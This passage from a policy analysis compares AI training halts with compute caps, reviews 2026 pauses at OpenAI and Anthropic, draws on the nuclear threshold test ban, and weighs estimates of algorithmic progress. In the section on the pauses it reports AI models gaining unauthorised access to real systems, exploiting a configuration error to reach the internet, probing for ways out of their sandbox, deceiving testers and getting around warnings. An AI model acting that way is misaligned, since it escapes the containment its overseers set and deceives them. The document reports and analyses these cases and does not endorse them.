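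But a shortage at current prices does not mean that customers would buy 3.5 times as much at those prices. To cover the rent of its research chips, Anthropic would have needed first-half revenue of $22.2 billion instead of $16.3 billion, ignoring commissions. If it sold 3.5 times as much, its average price could fall by about 60 per cent and the freed chips would still cover their rent. That is a comfortable margin for one company acting alone, but in an industry-wide halt its competitors would put their research chips on the market in the same month, and prices could fall by more than 60 per cent. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its latest models to win customers.

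Inference could probably absorb part of the freed computing power quickly and more of it over a year or two as demand grows, but it seems unlikely to absorb all of it at once at a profit. The rest need not stand idle, since the AI Futures Project suggests safety research as the other main use. That research would earn nothing, but most experiments also earn nothing in the month a company runs them.

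### Costs that remain under a cap

A cap would still hurt companies whose investors expect fast growth. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, or about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only because they expect the business to grow. A 10% fall would erase $200 billion, more than any monthly cost in the ledger. Such falls also happen without a cap: *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances.

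A lower share price hurts AI companies indirectly, because they pay staff partly in shares and sell new shares to cover their bills. OpenAI is more exposed because it depends more on investors. The companies also signed their computing contracts expecting to grow. Anthropic's five largest deals cost $103 billion a year, about one and a half times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it could not pay for them out of sales even if a cap only froze its revenue.

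Whether a cap would have that effect depends on where investors expect the growth to come from. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to automate its own research, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. A cap at today's level would leave that plan largely intact, so investors who believe in the plan might not mind the cap much. This is awkward for the cap's supporters, because the plan is also what worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

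Customers could also leave for companies outside the cap. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, so they can switch without breaking a long contract, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest bring in about a quarter of revenue. A weaker product may reduce sales growth quickly, though the evidence is weak. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by 47 per cent in the third, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that users liked less than their predecessors and to a strong new model from OpenAI. Others blame the season, and 47 per cent is still substantial growth.

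Foreign rivals would become a danger later under a cap than under a halt. If only the United States halted training, American models would stop improving at once and every foreign developer could catch up. If it capped training instead, foreign developers that are now far behind in computing would have to reach the American limit before larger runs gave them an advantage, and American companies could keep improving their methods in the meantime. This may be the strongest economic argument for a cap if one country acts alone.

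The objection that a halt costs too much is much weaker if all the leading countries take part. Each company does some of its research only to avoid losing customers to the others. If they all halt together, none of them loses customers this way, so the industry as a whole loses less than the sum of what each company would lose by halting alone.

### If governments pay

A government could take over the committed costs by compensating companies or by renting the research chips itself. Paying for all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing would cost about $3 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, if OpenAI still uses half of its $50 billion for research, as it did in 2025, and Anthropic keeps spending at the rate of the first half of the year. The cost would soon rise. If two-thirds of the computing payments that Anthropic owes over the next 12 months are for research, the yearly total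 would be about $70 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of US federal spending.

Not all of that cost would be a loss to the country. The rent moves from taxpayers to data centre owners, who would have received it anyway. The real loss to the public is the work the chips would otherwise have done, and a government that holds the lease can make up for some of it by using the chips for safety research or science.

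Compensation would have to be limited to contracts signed before a fixed date. Otherwise companies could sign large non-cancellable leases, expecting the state to pay. Compensation would also be hard to defend politically, at least for Anthropic, which has enough cash to cover the costs of a training halt for years. And no government is likely to insure shareholders. Covering a 10% fall in Anthropic's value alone would cost almost as much as three years of research computing for both companies.

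Several governments could keep private companies under a halt and jointly finance one public project to do whatever frontier training they still allowed. The project could take over the idle leases and hire the researchers, which would remove two of the cap's three advantages over a halt. If all participating companies could sell what the project produced, they would not lose customers to one another's new models either. Shareholders would lose most, because the next frontier model would no longer belong to any one company.

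If the government compensated companies for a training halt, the halt would cost them little more in its first year than a cap would. Taxpayers would pay the difference, and a government that seriously feared the next model might well consider 1 per cent of its budget a reasonable price.

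## What happened when AI companies paused and when nuclear states capped test size

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, at their own expense. Their pauses are a first test of whether costs push a restriction towards a cap. If they do, whoever pauses will keep the activities that earn money or preserve their position, making the pause a partial limit. Almost any pause short of a shutdown is partial, so that alone is weak evidence. What the companies gave up, and whether they based their limits on the size of a training run, would be more informative.

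| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments for reinforcement learning | Sales of existing products | About a month | Anthropic had rebuilt its checks |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, product work | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | New security requirements were in place |
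| Anthropic, summer | Training in higher-risk environments; some hacking tests | Lower-risk training, sales | Several weeks | New monitoring was in place for most environments |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales and a product launch | 11 days | OpenAI had repaired flaws and blocked internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Sales, other research | At least six weeks | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

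### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided job by job what could restart. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while researchers used smaller runs to test the new safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued.

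OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. When it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. For most of August the pause had resembled a scale cap, with the largest run on hold and smaller ones in progress, but by September it looked more like the reverse. OpenAI seems to have decided which runs to allow based on how safely it could contain them. Size presumably mattered only because a larger run was likely to produce a model that was harder to contain.

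The pause didn't keep OpenAI's models small either. In early August, the company slowed the release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking abilities. This might have been the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

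OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Idle chips could have cost far more. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget goes to research, two weeks of research computing costs almost $1 billion. That is an upper limit, because much of the research never stopped. Some costs will continue after the pause, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers.

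### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's first two pauses concerned its reinforcement learning environments. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software the model works in, and a rule for scoring its attempts. A faulty one can reward the model for cheating. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent and reinstated those only after fixing them.

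Anthropic's summer pause followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. It also suspended external hacking tests of those models and, briefly, internal ones. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, although some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. OpenAI had by then disclosed its own pause, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted, so neither company gave the other an uninterrupted chance to get ahead.

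*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on these events, argues that neither company fully paused and that each stopped the parts of its work it could not trust. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the same time, but the commentary assumes its training had finished well before.

Anthropic's security drive, which began in early April, also does not fit the prediction. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning. Most teams did not meet the conditions for returning to their old work until early summer. A company that was only protecting its revenue would have left its product engineers where they were. One could argue that the drive did protect revenue, because a theft of Anthropic's models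 would have cost it more than some late features, but by that reasoning almost any precaution protects revenue.

### The September pause and the two GPT-6.1 models

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

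During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

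This pause also stopped inference inside the company, so in that respect it went further than a training halt. Yet OpenAI launched a new product during the pause. At the end of September it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its flagship. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reported that internal tests had found the upgrade better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, and had also found problems with deception. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reported that OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it abandoned Astra.

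In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI claims that Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price per token. OpenAI compared Sol with the Astra model already on sale, and nobody outside the company can say how Sol compares with the upgrade OpenAI shelved. In one test of computer use, Sol came within 2.1 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. But Sol was somewhat less safe, trying to get around warnings in 23.5 per cent of cases in one test, against 17.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 64.4 per cent for the previous Sol.

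OpenAI gave up a better flagship, but it could still sell the existing one and offer a model close to it at a much lower price. That fits the prediction fairly well. It is weaker evidence about a scale cap, because a model's low price doesn't show how large its training run was.

### Anthropic's broken pledge and its delayed run

Anthropic had once promised to do more than any of this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, committed it to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, basing its decision on what would happen if one developer paused and the others did not. The new policy relies on a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic describes the goals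 as "no hard commitments", although it says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

All of Anthropic's pauses in the table came after it had dropped the pledge, so the company evidently did not need the pledge in order to pause. But without it, Anthropic could decide for itself what to stop and for how long.

The most recent pause most closely resembles a limit on the next large training run. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and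 related work, and that its current models would stay available.

During those weeks Anthropic is roughly like a company under a scale cap. But the delay has no FLOP limit, and it ends when Anthropic decides its safeguards are good enough. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if he were not satisfied by January.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run or will see the day it starts. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. It also notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the products that earned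 money that quarter arrived on time.

Despite the delay, Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The law he proposes would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That is closer to the 2023 open letter's limit on capability than to a limit on compute.

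In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. A six-week delay would provide only a small fraction of the time needed.

### Money, safety and competition

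The companies kept selling their existing products during each of these pauses, as predicted. But a company that cared only about safety might have done the same, because the models had misbehaved during training and testing, often without the safeguards that surround a commercial product. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It had also paused its own staff's access to an earlier model that, by OpenAI's account, kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

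To separate the two explanations, we have to look at decisions where safety and money conflicted. Several of these are hard to explain by revenue alone. OpenAI gave up the sales of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic put off new features in the spring, and by Amodei's account it held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost a good part of its lead as a result. When OpenAI moved work to its more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety.

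Other decisions look more commercial. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to investors' demands for new models and the fear of falling behind. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

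Competition probably explains the length of the pauses better than the cost of idle chips does. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wants Congress to impose the wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, so he seems ready to accept a longer wait if his rivals must wait too.

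If so, government compensation for idle chips would do little to lengthen a pause unless the same rule bound the company's competitors.

A short pause can still succeed, however. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. OpenAI's 11-day pause may have been long enough to repair the flaws the company found, but we can't tell from it whether the company would have waited 11 months if the repairs had taken that long.

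The evidence is limited. Two companies paused for a few weeks at a time on terms they chose, and most of what is known about the pauses comes from those companies. A company that designs its own pause will choose one it can tolerate. The pauses support the prediction that restrictions will be partial, but give little support to the prediction that restrictions will cap scale. The companies chose what to stop based on the type of training, the tools a model could use or the state of their security, never on how many FLOP a training run used.

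The AI companies that paused also had little reason to use a FLOP limit, because a company can ask its own engineers which work is dangerous. A numerical limit becomes useful when rivals have to check on each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited the size of their nuclear tests.

### The nuclear precedent

American and Soviet negotiators began discussing an end to nuclear tests in 1958. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could not agree about tests underground. Seismometers could detect a large underground explosion from another continent but could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the two sides never agreed on how many visits to allow.

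On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb. With a limit this high, neither side had to detect every small explosion. Both could also keep testing, which their armed forces and weapons laboratories wanted to do to check old warheads and develop new ones. China and France had stayed out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and were still testing, so a complete ban would have restrained the superpowers but not them. The two leaders also wanted something to sign at their Moscow summit, because their talks on limiting missiles had stalled.

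Nobody earned revenue from nuclear tests, so the treaty is evidence only about the part of the prediction that concerns preserving one's position. It supports that part, but the difficulty of verification was at least as good a reason to limit test size.

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing, and both countries tested large devices in the interval. AI companies would have the same reason to rush their largest training runs if a government announced a scale cap long before it took effect.

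Weapons development continued under the limit. In 1983 the United States introduced the B83 bomb, with a maximum yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. This was possible partly because designers could test a warhead at reduced yield and calculate how it would behave at full yield. AI developers similarly extrapolate from small training runs. But the treaty limited only tests, so a state could deploy a weapon it had never tested at full yield. A scale cap would be stricter in this respect, because a company cannot sell a large model without first training it.

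Better accuracy also made yield less important. A standard approximation for a warhead's power to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Here Y is the yield, and CEP, or circular error probable, is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. Halving that distance makes K four times as large, which would otherwise take eight times the yield. American and Soviet missiles became much more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s, so they became more dangerous to silos without larger warheads. Similarly, more efficient algorithms could make AI models more capable without training runs that exceed a cap.

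Supporters of a complete ban thought the 150-kiloton threshold was far too high, because most underground tests were already smaller and both countries could continue most of their programmes. They also feared that a partial agreement would relieve the pressure for a full one. Hawks in the United States worried that the Soviet Union would cheat, and the Reagan administration later accused it of probable violations. Many seismologists disagreed, because the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried vibrations better than the ground in Nevada did, so the same seismic reading indicated a smaller explosion there.

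The treaty's defenders could say that it prevented full-force tests of new megaton-range warheads and so made designers less sure of them. It also gave both sides a reason to improve their measurements. The negotiators accepted from the start that nobody could predict a yield exactly, so they agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. A scale cap would need a similar allowance if regulators accepted estimates of training compute with a margin of 30 per cent. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit until the treaty entered into force. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990 with stronger provisions for verification.

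The treaty also committed the superpowers to continue negotiating towards a complete ban. But each carried out more than 200 tests after the limit took effect, and a complete ban opened for signature only in 1996. It is hard to tell whether the threshold delayed that ban or sustained the effort to reach it, because nobody knows whether they would have accepted anything stricter in 1974.

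## How fast AI improves when training compute stops growing

How much a scale cap slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from larger training runs rather than from better use of runs of the same size.

Researchers usually write effective compute as A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, and assume that capability depends only on the product. A cap at today's level freezes T for the company with the largest run, so further progress from training has to come from A.

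Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. It then fits these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

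Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, which means multiplying compute by about 2.7. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect:

ECI = constant + 6.5 × ln(A × T)

Suppose efficiency triples every year and the compute in the largest run grows 4.5-fold, close to its long-run average. Better efficiency then adds about 7 points a year (6.5 × ln 3), and larger runs add about 10 (6.5 × ln 4.5). A cap would remove the 10 points from larger runs, a little under 60 per cent of yearly progress. Progress that now takes one year would then take about two years and four months.

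If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, it would add 15 points on its own, and the cap would remove only about two-fifths of the total.

The figure of 6.5 may be too high, but it cancels out when we compare the two contributions. Cunningham and colleagues got the figure by comparing many models, and the models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better methods. Some of the gain they attribute to compute may come from those methods.

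### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

The usual figure of threefold growth comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The figure covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, so it is best read as a description of past progress. Ho now has doubts about it. He explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the paper treated all developers as equally good at any given time, which is clearly false, and that correcting this could make growth as much as nine times slower.

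In a 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of sixfold growth. They first measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family differ in size but share data and methods, so this separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. They then attributed any frontier progress that compute growth could not explain to better methods. The result depends heavily on which family is used. It is four- or fivefold with the two older Llama families and 20-fold with Llama 3.1, and the full uncertainty range runs from no growth to 50-fold.

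The same paper also directly estimates progress at fixed training compute. Capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale, compared with 0.55 units for the actual frontier, so a cap would remove about 45 per cent of progress. But the 0.3 could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5, so the loss could be anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent.

In the Epoch AI article, Ho's current best guess is tenfold growth once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This is his judgment from several studies rather than a new measurement, and he admits that it might change from one day to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

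The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The study tracks, over time, the smallest training run that had reached each of a series of scores on another benchmark index. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median score and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average, with weights based on the author's judgment. Results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

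A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable and that developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the benchmarks. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with a range from twofold to 200-fold. Their views were closer than they first seemed, because the commenter also thought threefold was too low and predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year for one score.

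MIRI measured catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls after one developer has reached it. Under a cap, this rate affects how soon small developers could match today's best models with runs far below the limit. But it is a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, while the leading company under a cap has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing level of capability, but doesn't let a developer reach a higher level with a run as large as the largest so far.

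| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly growth in A | ECI points a year under a cap | Share of progress a cap removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 7 | 58% |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly reflecting pre-training | 6x | 12 | 46% |
| Epoch AI | A judgment about all training | 10x | 15 | 40% |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training | 16–60x | Not comparable | Not comparable |

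The last two columns are illustrative and use the same assumptions as before, a slope of 6.5 and compute growth of 4.5-fold a year.

Combined with tenfold growth in efficiency, those assumptions imply that models would gain about 25 points a year without a cap. Claude Opus 4.8 is only 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than a year earlier. At least one of the inputs is therefore probably too high, though this is a rough check because Anthropic also had a stronger model by the time Opus 4.8 came out.

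Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If compute only doubles in a year while efficiency grows tenfold, a cap that prevents the doubling removes less than a quarter of that year's progress. A cap at today's level therefore matters most when companies are about to scale up again, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

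Ho also finds it odd that efficiency could grow tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms do not look very different. He thinks there are two likely explanations, which have opposite implications for a cap.

One explanation for the growth in efficiency is better data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web, but now they filter it, rewrite it and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, cites AI companies' spending on this work. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which seemed to come from the big AI companies. A cap at today's level would not restrict most of this work. If data explains most of the growth in efficiency, there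 is no obvious reason for that growth to stop when training runs stop growing.

The other explanation is that much of the measured efficiency gain depends on the size of the run, which would make a cap far more effective.

### Gains that only large runs can use

The 2024 paper implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well.

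Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for untested innovations added, the explained gain was less than 100-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If both trends continue up to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the advantage would reach 352-fold.

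A discovery about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data gives a further 3.7-fold gain at that size. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold when they include the improvements that do not depend on scale.

Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain:

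ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

The 88 per cent applies to the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, not to the original 22,000-fold figure. The gap between the two figures might come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

If they are right, some of what looked like steady progress in algorithms came from the growth of training runs. Suppose a company trains ever larger models of one modern design and never improves its methods. Its efficiency seems to rise by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with earlier transformers. Years of rapid growth in A therefore don't guarantee that A would keep growing once T stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

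Gundlach's later article, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency grows only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. In the illustration above, that would add 3 ECI points a year, and a cap would remove about three-quarters of progress. However, the estimate excludes gains from better data, which developers could still make under a cap.

The experiments behind these results used very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Extending the results to 2023 budgets means projecting trends across roughly five orders of magnitude, and a cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP is almost 40,000 times higher still. The main finding is fairly robust to errors in the measured trends, since the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress if the difference between the LSTM and transformer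 trends is 25 per cent larger or smaller. But none of the experiments tested the effect of data, and none covered anything invented after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho thinks better data is the more plausible explanation for recent progress, because models improved even when training compute hardly grew.

A cap at today's level would also let developers keep the gains they already get from scale. They could still train transformers with 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and they could use any new design that works best in large runs up to the same limit. They would lose the extra gains that existing methods would have given them in larger runs.

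### When better methods stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show how progress could stall:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. While A is smaller than T, better methods raise capability as they do in the usual formula. Once A is larger than T, further improvements have no effect until the runs grow.

Suppose a cap fixes T at 100 while A starts at 50 and triples each year. The units are arbitrary.

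| Years under the cap | A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 150 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 450 | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 135,000 | 10,000 |

With the usual formula, capability rises 27-fold in three years. With the other formula, it doubles and then stops rising, even though researchers keep inventing better methods as fast as before. Without a cap, 4.5-fold growth in T would have raised capability to 67,500 after the first year.

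The result depends on how far A is below T when the cap begins, and nobody has measured that. Progress would continue at full speed for just over four years if A started at 1 instead of 50, but would stop immediately if A were already above T.

Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme case, not a description of real AI systems, and they also give the best reply to it. Companies have kept making their training runs larger, so their researchers have looked for methods that suit larger runs. If runs could no longer grow, companies would want methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, as academic labs with few chips already do. Economists call this kind of shift in research directed technical change.

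Ho is sceptical that large gains of this kind are easy to find, because otherwise somebody would probably have found them already. That doubt is reasonable, but it is weaker if few people had a strong reason to look. It would also matter how long companies expect the cap to last. A company that expected it to end within a year might keep working on methods for larger runs, while one that expected it to last ten years would have to change its research.

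### Would research slow down too?

The growth of A depends on research. A cap at today's level would not limit the compute used for experiments, but it could slow research indirectly. If weaker models bring in less revenue, companies can buy fewer chips for experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, have a model that shows how much this might matter. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute and on how much researchers have already discovered. Over time, this gives:

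growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Here, s measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and r measures how much algorithmic progress a given growth in experimental compute produces. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon.

In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, growth in computing slows from about 2028. Under this analysis, the slowdown delays AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by seven years relative to the past trend. At 50 per cent reliability, the delay is about four years, from 2029 to 2033.

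The seven-year figure comes from a scenario in which training compute and experimental compute both keep growing, but more slowly. Under a scale cap, the largest training run stops growing while experimental compute can keep growing at its old rate, so the figure is not a forecast for a cap.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. If both kinds of compute had been growing equally fast, freezing the size of training runs would remove 1/1.95, or about half, of the time horizon's growth rate. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double about every 14.

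The paper also describes a version that counts human researchers. With its figures for OpenAI, which include staff growth of 60 per cent a year, and 4.5-fold compute growth, a cap would remove about two-thirds of the growth. The loss is larger because staff numbers grow more slowly than compute, so research contributes less to progress.

Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models. If the gains do level off, slower growth in compute would cause longer delays than they forecast.

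A more serious weakness is the assumption that only experimental compute limits research. This rules out AI systems speeding up research by doing more of the work. That simplification may have been reasonable in 2025, but it is harder to defend now that companies use so much compute to run AI systems for their own researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

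### Which discoveries would a cap have prevented?

A cap could also slow research by forbidding experiments that researchers need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI examined 36 pre-training innovations used in the openly available models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

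Researchers could have made about half of these innovations under a rule limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no operations to test, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, on machines with eight chips. A cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP is more than 12 million times that amount.

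The compute behind such innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 and 5×10²⁶ FLOP in about 2035. Even then, most experiments could go ahead, because Barnett's figures add up all the runs in a paper, while a scale cap would apply to each model separately.

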